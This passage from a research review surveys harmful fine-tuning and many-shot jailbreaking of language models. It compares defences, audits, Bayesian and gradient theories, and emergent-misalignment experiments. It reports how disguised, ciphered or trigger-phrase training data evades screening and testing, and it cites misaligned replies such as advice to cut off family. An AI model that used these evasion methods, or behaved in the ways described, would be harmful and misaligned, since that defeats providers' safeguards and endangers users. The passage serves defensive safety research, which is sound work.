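In August 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues disputed the reassuring half of this in *DataRx*. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, using LoRA at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate did much more damage on most tasks. After training at that rate, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 20% of requests on average, Qwen2.5 7B to 19% and Mistral 7B to 79%. Fine-tuning did not cause all of this, since the untuned models already gave harmful answers to 13%, 10% and 66% of requests on one of the three test sets. Mistral, the least safe before fine-tuning, got substantially worse even at the lower rate.

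Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier work had used safer models and gentler training, and a result in the 2024 paper supports this. Before any tuning, its Llama 2 model refused 78% of harmless questions that sounded alarming. A model that cautious can become much less likely to refuse before it starts answering harmful requests. So the 2024 conclusion may well hold for very cautious models and gentle training, but it is a poor guide to other models. Honest users also have a reason to train less gently, because the higher learning rate usually gave better results on the task.

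### Screening the training data

On a hosted service, where the developer runs the training, the simplest defence is to reject harmful examples before they reach the model. Early filters missed most of them. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used and 21 of the 100 answers, and the check on OpenAI's fine-tuning service stopped none of them. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100. Capable models can therefore catch openly harmful data, and removing it doesn't worsen an honest customer's results on the task, but the provider has to inspect private data.

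Screening the fine-tuning data fails when each example looks harmless on its own. GPT-4 flagged none of the persona examples, and Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded requests. Other attackers write the harmful text in a cipher or hide a few bad examples in a large, otherwise harmless file.

Wang and colleagues propose judging training data by how much it would change the model's behavior, as well as by its content. One way to do this would be to run the original model on the training requests and count its refusals. This test might have flagged their reworded data, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 34% of those requests before fine-tuning. It would probably have missed the persona-style data they used for comparison, because the model refused only 8% of those requests.

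### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can also add its own examples to the customer's file, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate after training was 23%, compared with 92% without them. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 32% to 20%, and adding 1,000 did no better. The model remained less safe than it had been before tuning in every case.

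Some safety examples help much more than others. Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite their safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data. In their test on GPT-3.5, 56% of responses were harmful after a disguised attack. Making ordinary safety examples 10% of the fine-tuning data reduced this to 24%, and the rewritten ones reduced it to zero. Task accuracy barely changed, although with another disguise it fell from 76% to 69%. The provider must rewrite the examples for each customer, and in the Llama 2 tests, models trained on rewritten examples tended to refuse more harmless questions than models trained on ordinary ones.

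DataRx is a method for choosing safety examples that teach a model something it doesn't already do. For each harmful request in a safety dataset, it uses the model's activations to compare the model's own answer with the recommended refusal, then chooses the requests where the two differ most. The table shows average harmful-response rates after task training at the higher learning rate, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

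| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy data. BeaverTails does contain harmful answers, since Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, used 9,000 of them to attack models. Zhang and colleagues' headline result for Llama 3, a fall from 59% to 14%, is therefore relative to random BeaverTails examples, which had made the model less safe. Compared with adding nothing, the fall was from 20% to 14%. For Llama 3 and Mistral, using the better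 dataset mattered more than selecting good examples from the worse one.

Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. The main drawback was over-refusal, because the mixtures that made models safer usually also made them refuse more harmless requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that mixing controls only a model's average behaviour over the safety examples, so the model can get worse on particular kinds of request while the average looks good.

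### Limiting how far the weights move

LoRA protects safety to some extent because it restricts how training can change the model. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this protection weakened as the harmless training set grew. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate was 2% after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples and 45% after 5,000, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 5% to 9%. Another method, ASAM, steers training towards weights where small further changes make little difference. It helped Llama 3.1 much less, with rates of 63% after 100 examples and 69% after 5,000.

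LoRA also preserved general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, Llama 3.1's MMLU score was 65% with LoRA and 28% with full fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues usually got lower task accuracy when they trained more gently, at the lower learning rate. A provider can still impose gentler training by limiting which settings customers control. In 2023, OpenAI let customers control only the number of epochs.

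A more elaborate method, *Antibody* (2026), prepares the model in advance and then weights training examples differently during the customer's fine-tuning. It kept the harmful score below 10% as training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, while an earlier defence called Booster became much weaker over the same range. But at a learning rate of 0.0001, Antibody's harmful score also began to climb steeply. That is half the higher rate in the DataRx experiments, though learning rates aren't exactly comparable between set-ups.

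None of this makes LoRA a defence against someone who trains on openly harmful examples. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA for their attacks.

### Restoring safety afterwards

A few safety examples can repair a fine-tuned model, as we would expect if fine-tuning leaves its recognition of harmful requests intact. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples returned their models to a harmful-response rate of 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Most scores on general tests hardly changed, but one reading-comprehension score fell by 11 percentage points.

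Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) corrected fine-tuned models without further training in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*. They calculated the difference between the original model's activations for safe and unsafe answers, then added it to the tuned model's activations in the places where that difference mattered most. Preparing the correction took two to ten minutes, and applying it to each tuned model took less than a hundredth of a second. The harmful-response rate of models trained on harmful data fell from 60% to below 1%. The share of ordinary requests that the model answered fell from 99.4% to 98.1%.

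Restored safety may be no more durable than the original. Guo and colleagues gave some models extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful test requests, but full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the share they answered to between 60% and 86%. A provider would need to repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job.

The provider can instead leave the tuned model unchanged and intervene when it answers. *MetaDefense* (2025) describes a defence that works before and while the model writes each answer. In a test with a disguised attack on a news-sorting task, the defended model's harmful-response rate was 2.0% after 20 epochs and 2.4% after 100. Without a defence, the rate rose from 41% to 74%, and with five other defences it ended between 69% and 75%. The defended model also sorted news more accurately than the undefended one.

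### Testing the tuned model before release

Tests like OpenAI's can catch accidental damage and crude attacks, but an attacker can train a model to behave well until a secret phrase appears. Qi and colleagues trained such a model, which gave harmful answers to 4% of test requests without the phrase and 63% of the same requests with it.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more flexible test. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for reading the training file, questioning the model before and after tuning, and running safety tests. It could work out from the file how an attacker meant to use the model, for example by learning a cipher, and then test the model in the same way. It audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. One attack trained the model on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave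 on unrelated questions. All the models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attacks had evaded its existing safeguards.

The auditor caught 56% of the attacks when the researchers set its threshold so that 1% of audits of harmless jobs raised an alarm. With a standard safety test as its only tool, it caught 19%. At the 56% and 1% rates, if a provider ran 100,000 jobs and 100 were malicious, the auditor would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag 999 harmless jobs, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. The true false-alarm rate is uncertain because the estimate rests on repeated audits of only five harmless jobs. Some of the alarms in those audits had a basis, since harmless training can weaken safety.

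Egler and colleagues list three checks currently used on hosted models: filtering the training data, testing the tuned model and moderating its answers. These complement one another, since moderation can catch a harmful answer triggered by a secret phrase that testing missed. But the eight attacks show that OpenAI's checks had gaps in 2025. Google and Microsoft, which still tune models for customers, face the same problem.

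### When the weights are public

All these defences depend on whoever runs the training. People who download an open-weight model can protect it from accidental damage, for instance by using LoRA and adding well-chosen refusals to the training data, but the developer can't make them do so and never sees that data. Against a deliberate attacker, the developer has to rely on protections built into the weights before release, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *TamperBench*.

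Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and sorted them into two groups. Most try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, for example by simulating an attack during safety training and teaching the model to withstand it. The others try to make harmful training destroy the model's general abilities, so that the attacker is left with a useless model. In both groups, the developer has to prepare for an attack of limited size, and an attacker can train for longer than the developer prepared for.

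To see what longer training does, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models and trained each on the 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. All 72 defended runs made the model more harmful. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.37, and the smallest rise was 0.02. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

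One defence, VAA, did work on one model, Zephyr 7B, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.07. But it also lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.66 to 0.43 before the attack began. On Qwen3 8B, the same defence let harmfulness rise to 0.24 by the end of training at the highest rate. General ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26 over the same training, so the resulting model would be of little use to an attacker.

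In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues searched for the worst case by running nine attacks, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack and model. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. For every model, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences, at least one of these attacks raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. They also cite a review which found that developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers found that the best lasted only several hundred.

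*INSEP* (November 2026) gives an even lower figure for a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defence tested had a harm score within 0.07 of the undefended model's. The researchers left this kind of attack out of their main comparison because its results did not distinguish one defence from another.

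## Do the two kinds of learning work in the same way?

A model that reads a set of examples and a model trained on the same set often give similar answers. But they differ in their internal activations, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how they handle rewording. The most direct comparisons used harmless tasks such as sorting news, so it is unclear how far these differences extend to harmful behaviour.

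According to one theory of in-context learning, the model uses demonstrations as evidence about what kind of text it is reading. According to another, reading the demonstrations is a temporary form of fine-tuning. Both could be right, because the first describes how the model's probabilities change and the second describes the computation that changes them.

### Demonstrations as evidence

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. Pretraining text comes in many kinds, and a model predicts the next token better if it can infer which kind it is processing. For example, a refusal after a harmful request suggests a dialogue with a cautious assistant, while a helpful answer suggests a dialogue in which the next request will probably get an answer too.

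Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining such clues. Let H be the hypothesis that the assistant in this dialogue answers harmful requests, and R the hypothesis that it refuses them. After a set of demonstrations D,

P(H | D) / P(R | D) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | R)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of H against R after reading. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second measures how much better H predicts the demonstrations than R does. If the n demonstrations are independent and each is r times as probable under H, the second factor is rⁿ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

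log posterior odds = log prior odds + n log r.

In an invented example, the prior odds are one in a million and each demonstration multiplies them by 1.2, so the behaviour can appear suddenly.

| Demonstrations | Odds of H against R | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 25 | about 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 50 | about 1 to 110 | 0.9% |
| 76 | about 1 to 1 | 51% |
| 100 | about 83 to 1 | 98.8% |

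Every demonstration adds the same amount to the log odds, but the share of harmful answers would stay near zero for the first 50 demonstrations and then rise to nearly 100% over the next 50. If safety training had lowered the prior odds by a factor of a million, to one in 10¹², the odds would become even at about 152 demonstrations instead of 76.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula that they could fit to real models. For two hypotheses it comes to

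P(next demonstrated answer | n demonstrations) = w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻.

Here w is the posterior probability of H. P⁺ is the probability that the model would give the demonstrated kind of answer if it were certain of H, and P⁻ is the corresponding probability if it were certain of R. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of H by (P⁺/P⁻)ˢ, where s measures how efficiently the model learns from one example.

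The formula separates three possible effects of safety training. The training might lower the prior, make each demonstration count for less, or lower P⁺, the level at which the curve flattens out. A low P⁺ corresponds to a high floor in the power law for many-shot jailbreaking.

### Bringing back suppressed behaviour

Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences to see which of these changes fine-tuning makes. The sequences came in equal shares from five random generators, so the priors should have been equal, and the formula's estimates of them were roughly equal. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sequences from one generator only, which suppressed the other four, and tried to revive the suppressed patterns by putting examples of them in the prompt.

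Light fine-tuning changed the prior a great deal but left the models' knowledge of the suppressed patterns mostly intact, so in-context examples could bring those patterns back. Heavier fine-tuning damaged the knowledge as well. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before in-context examples stopped reviving the old behaviour. DPO, the preference-optimisation method, affected more than the prior. It lowered the models' probabilities for sequences from all five generators, including the one it was meant to favour.

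Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. They used three sets of personality questions and a set of many-shot jailbreaking prompts built from HarmBench. The training lowered the estimated prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still approached certainty. They concluded that the training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples. Anil and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude models, where ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent.

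Even when the posterior is near certainty, the model may not always comply, because P⁺ may be well below 100%. This might help reconcile the result with that of Kim and colleagues, who found the finished Llama 3.1 8B fairly resistant to harmful demonstrations. The measurements also differed, since Arora and colleagues recorded the probabilities of tokens in the demonstrated responses, while Kim and colleagues judged complete answers.

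The Bayesian formula fits well, but so do formulas not derived from Bayesian reasoning. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, its average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a simple logistic curve. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. On the artificial sequences, however, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with language models being Bayesian learners but do not prove it.

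### Evidence with diminishing returns

If demonstrations are evidence, changing the prior separately should shift the whole learning curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations on two opposite kinds of example. Adding it pushes the model towards a behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the other way.

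Their formula for the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour is

log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^β.

Here b is the prior log odds, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of demonstrations. The constants a and γ scale the effects of steering and demonstrations. The exponent β, which the paper writes as 1 − α, lies between 0 and 1, so each demonstration adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of nihilist. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. As N^β grew, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve, and steering moved the curve left or right, as a change in the prior should. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B,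 and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B fitted the formula equally well but took on the personas after only a few demonstrations.

The formula also worked on a task with no persona, in which the demonstrations swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations to learn the swap. So the pattern is not limited to bad behaviour, which supports Anil and colleagues' suspicion that models learn from harmful and harmless examples in the same way.

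A correlation of 0.98 is limited evidence for the theory. When the researchers left out one steering strength, they still fitted the formula to the same questions, with the same numbers of demonstrations, at nearby strengths. The test shows that the formula predicts well near the strengths used to fit it, but it doesn't show that the formula would hold for 1,000 demonstrations or for requests that need a long harmful answer. Very strong steering made the model's answers no better than chance, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

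Bayes' theorem also doesn't explain why each additional demonstration has less effect, since independent demonstrations should each add the same amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues included the exponent to match the power-law curves in earlier studies. The effect may shrink because demonstrations repeat one another, so the fiftieth psychopathic answer gives a model little new information.

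### How much protection does a lower prior buy?

The exponent matters a good deal for safety. Without steering, the formula gives even odds when the accumulated evidence cancels the prior, at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/β).

If β = 1, doubling the size of the log prior odds doubles the number of demonstrations an attacker needs. If β = 0.5, it quadruples the number. In the table, γ is set so that prior odds of one in a million take 76 demonstrations to overcome at each value of β. The table then shows the effect of lowering the prior.

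| Prior odds | β = 1 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 152 | 192 | 304 |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 228 | 329 | 684 |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 304 | 483 | 1,216 |

With β = 1, making the prior a million times smaller always raises the number of demonstrations needed by 76. With β = 0.5, the first such reduction raises it by 228 and the next by 380. Safety training that only lowers the prior therefore gives more protection if evidence accumulates slowly.

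Lowering the prior is still unlikely to be enough with long context windows. A million tokens can hold roughly 6,700 demonstrations of 150 tokens each. To offset that many, the prior odds would have to be about one in 10⁵⁶ with β = 0.5, and one in 10⁵²⁶ with β = 1. No developer could check odds that small by sampling answers. A developer who reduced γ or P⁺ would not have to rely on such an extreme prior.

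Diminishing returns also mean that the earliest demonstrations have the largest effect. In the β = 0.5 column, the first demonstration multiplies the odds by almost five, while the 76th multiplies them by only 1.1. So a short prompt would do more damage than the linear rule predicts, and a very long one would do less.

### Reading as a gradient step

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent, in which each example moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, or measure of error, fastest. Several groups have proposed that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, behaves as if its weights had taken such a step after it reads an example, even though the stored weights stay the same.

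Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, gave this idea an exact form. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to a small network. Let a be the attention layer's output when the model reads a question alone, a_C its output when demonstrations come first, and W the first table of weights in the small network. Then

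W·a_C = (W + ΔW)·a, where ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

So the demonstrations have exactly the same effect on the block's output as changing W by ΔW and leaving the demonstrations out.

An example with single numbers shows why this works. Suppose W is 3 and the attention output is 2 without demonstrations and 5 with them. With the demonstrations, the next step computes 3 × 5 = 15. It would get the same result without them if W were 7.5, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. For almost any change in the input, some change in the weight has the same effect. The identity therefore holds for any text in the prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights.

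The implied weight change also depends on the question. If another question produced an attention output of 1 without the demonstrations and 2 with them, the equivalent weight would be 6 instead of 7.5. Fine-tuning has to produce a single set of weights for all questions, whereas the demonstrations act like a slightly different set for each. Dherin and colleagues note this difference and suggest approximating the many changes with a single average change.

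They also show that the implied weight changes, taken token by token, have the form of gradient steps. But they acknowledge that this follows from algebra, because any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. Fine-tuning uses a particular loss, the negative log-likelihood of the right answers, so supporting the theory requires evidence that reading demonstrations lowers a similar one.

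Some evidence comes from simplified settings. With a simpler kind of attention and carefully chosen weights, the implied weight change equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Dherin and colleagues also trained a transformer on linear regression, in which the model must infer from examples how to combine several numbers into a prediction. Reading the examples and fine-tuning on them reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the identity to more realistic transformer blocks. It also tested the identity on linear regression and left large models for later work.

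### Many-shot jailbreaking as temporary fine-tuning

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to safety. They argue that when a model reads N harmful demonstrations, it is in effect briefly fine-tuned on them. If so, many-shot jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning would be two versions of the same attack.

They support the claim with a measurement and a derivation. For the measurement, they took harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B normally refuse, and recorded the models' activations at the last token after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. They plotted the activations on a two-dimensional map that they had fitted to place ordinary harmful and harmless prompts in different regions. The activations lay mostly in the harmful region after one demonstration and moved closer to the harmless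 region with each increase, reaching it after 16.

This is good evidence that harmful demonstrations change the model's internal state gradually, well before the prompt becomes very long. It is weak evidence that the change resembles fine-tuning, because Chen and colleagues did not plot the effect of fine-tuning on the same demonstrations on the same map. The evidence theory also predicts a gradual drift. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, assume that a language model's belief in a persona corresponds to a position along one direction in its activations. A comparison with harmless demonstrations of equal length would also help separate the effect of harmful content from that of length, since Kim and colleagues found that other long text can weaken refusals.

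The derivation uses a first-order approximation, which replaces a curve by its tangent and works well close to the starting point. Let Z(x; θ) be the model's activations for a request x with weights θ, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on harmful example i. After a gradient step of size η on the average of N examples, the activations are

Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N) Σ ∇Z·gᵢ,

where ∇Z describes how the activations respond to small changes in the weights. So a small training step shifts the activations by about the sum of the shifts that each example would cause, divided by N.

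That is true of fine-tuning, but the left side assumes a gradient step. The approximation estimates how such a step changes the activations, and it cannot show that reading demonstrations has the same effect. To show that, Chen and colleagues rely on the identity from Dherin and colleagues, which holds for any text and does not establish that the implied change lowers the loss on harmful answers.

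The approximation also discards terms that grow with the square of the step. These are negligible when the step is small enough, but a change that turns refusal into compliance may not be small. The formula also divides by N, so it does not explain why more demonstrations should cause more drift. Sixteen examples with identical gradients would shift the activations only as far as one example would, unless η also grew with the number of examples.

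Chen and colleagues say that their approximation leaves out details of model architecture, text generation and alignment. They used the theory to design a defence that adds a refusal to the end of the prompt. The success of such a defence would not show whether the two kinds of learning work in the same way, because the added refusal also gives the model evidence that the assistant in the dialogue refuses.

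### Objections to the gradient theory

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that a transformer can carry out gradient descent as it reads, but argue that this is weak evidence about what language models do after training on ordinary text. Some earlier results came from models trained only on sets of worked examples, and others from weights that researchers set by hand. One such construction would require certain weight tables in a model the size of LLaMA 7B to be more than 99.99% zeros. The tables in the real model contain far fewer values near zero.

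Another problem is that language models can answer differently when their demonstrations are reordered, while gradient descent on the average of a batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues tried ten orders of eight demonstrations on LLaMA 7B. The order affected in-context learning more than it affected fine-tuning, even with training methods that process examples one after another.

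This is a difficulty for the evidence theory too, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same product. The formulas of Arora and Bigelow therefore predict no effect of order. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 random prompts for each setting, which smooths out such effects. Both theories may describe a model's average behaviour better than its response to any one prompt.

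Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA 7B's ten most likely next tokens after reading examples and after training on them. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. However, the training runs made up to 200 passes through at most eight examples, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that reading matches a full training run, but weaker evidence against the idea that it matches one small training step. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis and do not claim to have refuted it.

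Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined a study by Dai and colleagues that had reported similarities between the two kinds of learning in a real language model. They measured whether reading and fine-tuning changed the output of the attention layers in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same. The trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets. A model with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high on four of the five. On another measure, which compared changes in the model's attention patterns, the trained model scored higher than the random one on three of the five.

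Deutch and colleagues also found that information flows differently in the two kinds of learning. When a model reads, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also carries information back from later layers. They designed a form of gradient descent without this backward flow, and its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary gradient descent. A looser version of the theory may therefore be right, although 0.17 is still low.

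### Similar answers, different activations

Newer models show a similar gap. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models the same examples either in the prompt or as training data, then compared the activations layer by layer. The activations were most alike near the first and last layers and least alike in the middle, where the researchers expect a model to process the set of examples as a whole.

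The two methods also differed in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Qwen3 4B had similar accuracy after reading four examples of a news-sorting task (30%) and after training on them (28%), but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points after reading and 52 after training.

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the activations that demonstrations cause, before fine-tuning them in the usual way. On a sentiment task with four examples, this method reached 90% accuracy, compared with 65% for ordinary fine-tuning and 85% when the model only read the examples in its prompt. Weights can evidently store something close to what a model does when it reads examples, but ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't usually produce it.

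In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) report results that look more favourable to a shared mechanism. They gave a small Qwen2.5 model 16 examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or doubling a number. On 81% to 83% of test items, models fine-tuned on the examples gave the same output as the model that read them. Reading and training also shifted the activations after the last layer in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.72 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

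As Skianis and Likas point out, this shows only that the methods reach the same result, as any two methods that find the right answer would. The high similarity after the last layer is also consistent with the mismatch Mishra and colleagues saw in the middle layers. The agreement also depended on the format of the questions. When the researchers changed it, the model that read the examples still got 89% right, while one of the fine-tuned models fell to 48%.

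Skianis and Likas also tested the weight change implied by Dherin and colleagues' theory by writing a fixed version of it into the model. With this change, the model reached only 13% accuracy, against 89% when it read the examples. They tuned the fixed version only lightly, so a better one might do more. But the theory itself gives us reason to expect a poor result, since the exact change differs from question to question.

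Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare reading and training without assuming that they work alike. They measure how many bits each one saves a model when it predicts new data. For both, the average saving equals the information stored about the new question, plus a correction to the model's initial probabilities, minus whatever the model fails to use. Because the equation holds for any model and any way of storing the examples, it can show which method works better but not whether the methods share a mechanism.

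The correction term may matter for safety because it means that examples can help even when they contain no information about the particular question, for instance by showing what form an answer should take. Harmful demonstrations might work partly in this way, making any answer more likely than a refusal without providing information about how to carry out the final request. That would fit Anil and colleagues' finding that a varied set of harmful demonstrations could elicit answers on a topic the set did not cover.

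### What a shared mechanism would predict

Harmful demonstrations and harmful training data can both defeat safety training even if they work in different ways. If safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact and only makes the model unlikely to use them, anything that makes their use more likely will bring the harmful behavior back. Steering also does this, without the model learning from examples when it answers. The useful predictions are therefore those that would hold if learning from demonstrations and learning from training data shared a mechanism, but would probably fail if both only made the same abilities more likely to be used.

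If training and reading add the same kind of evidence, each training example should replace a fixed amount of evidence from demonstrations, and that amount should be the same for fraud as for violence. If the mechanisms are separate, there is no reason to expect the same amount for every topic. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of a model on 10, 20 or 40 harmful examples and then measuring how many demonstrations each copy needs before it complies. Finding only that fine-tuned copies need fewer demonstrations would not show a shared mechanism, because steering also reduces the number needed.

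If in-context learning and fine-tuning share a mechanism, the same sets of examples should also work well or badly in both. Fine-tuning on examples about discrimination alone should fail to unlock answers about deception, just as in-context demonstrations about discrimination failed to, while fine-tuning on a varied set should succeed. The two methods should also have similar side effects, including similar calibration and a similar response to rewording. Evidence from harmless tasks already counts against this last prediction.

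If in-context learning and fine-tuning share a mechanism, a defence against one should also help against the other. For example, if a developer trained a model so that each harmful demonstration in a prompt had less effect, harmful fine-tuning should also become slower, even though the developer never trained against it. A test of this prediction would have to exclude defences that simply make refusals more likely, since those should help against both attacks whether or not the mechanism is shared.

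The most direct test would be to compare activations inside the model. If the two kinds of learning work in the same way, harmful demonstrations and fine-tuning on the same examples should shift the activations in the same direction, including in the middle layers, and reversing that shift should restore refusals in both cases. Existing results hint at a difference. Chen and colleagues found that demonstrations moved the activations for harmful requests into the region of harmless ones, as if the model no longer detected the harm. Guo and colleagues argued that fine-tuning leaves this detection intact and disrupts the later steps that turn it into a refusal. But they fine-tuned on harmless examples, so a fair comparison would require using the same harmful examples for both methods.

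## When do bad examples spread to other behaviour?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026), although nothing in the training data was about those subjects. Bad behaviour on unrelated questions after a model has learned from narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. It goes further than the loss of refusals after fine-tuning, because the user doesn't have to ask for anything harmful.

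Fine-tuning a model on reckless advice about money, medicine or extreme sports can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Even examples of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can have this effect. Afonin and colleagues later found that narrow bad examples in a prompt could also cause emergent misalignment. The same examples can affect much of a model's other behaviour or hardly any of it, depending on the model and how the prompt presents them.

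### The same answers as behaviour or as documents

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts that each contained eight reckless answers about finance or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the answers as demonstrations, each a reply by the assistant to a user, and left the next reply for the model to write. The other presented the same answers, word for word, as document excerpts to consult. The model then answered 64 broad questions. The researchers used ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject.

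Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so incoherent replies did not count.

Misaligned replies were more frequent with demonstrations than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. All ten sets showed a gap for both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 points. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after documents it recommended learning some basic phrases and building a community.

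Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the model might have been giving more bad advice of the same kind. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 35 questions unrelated to finance, danger, health or crime. The rates were still 28.6% after finance demonstrations and 31.4% after sports demonstrations, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% after documents. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each reply found similar gaps.

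The document version left out the users' questions and the dialogue layout, and it did not end with a reply for the model to fill in. To find out which of these differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight finance answers in eight ways, seven of which appear below.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
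| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of the assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

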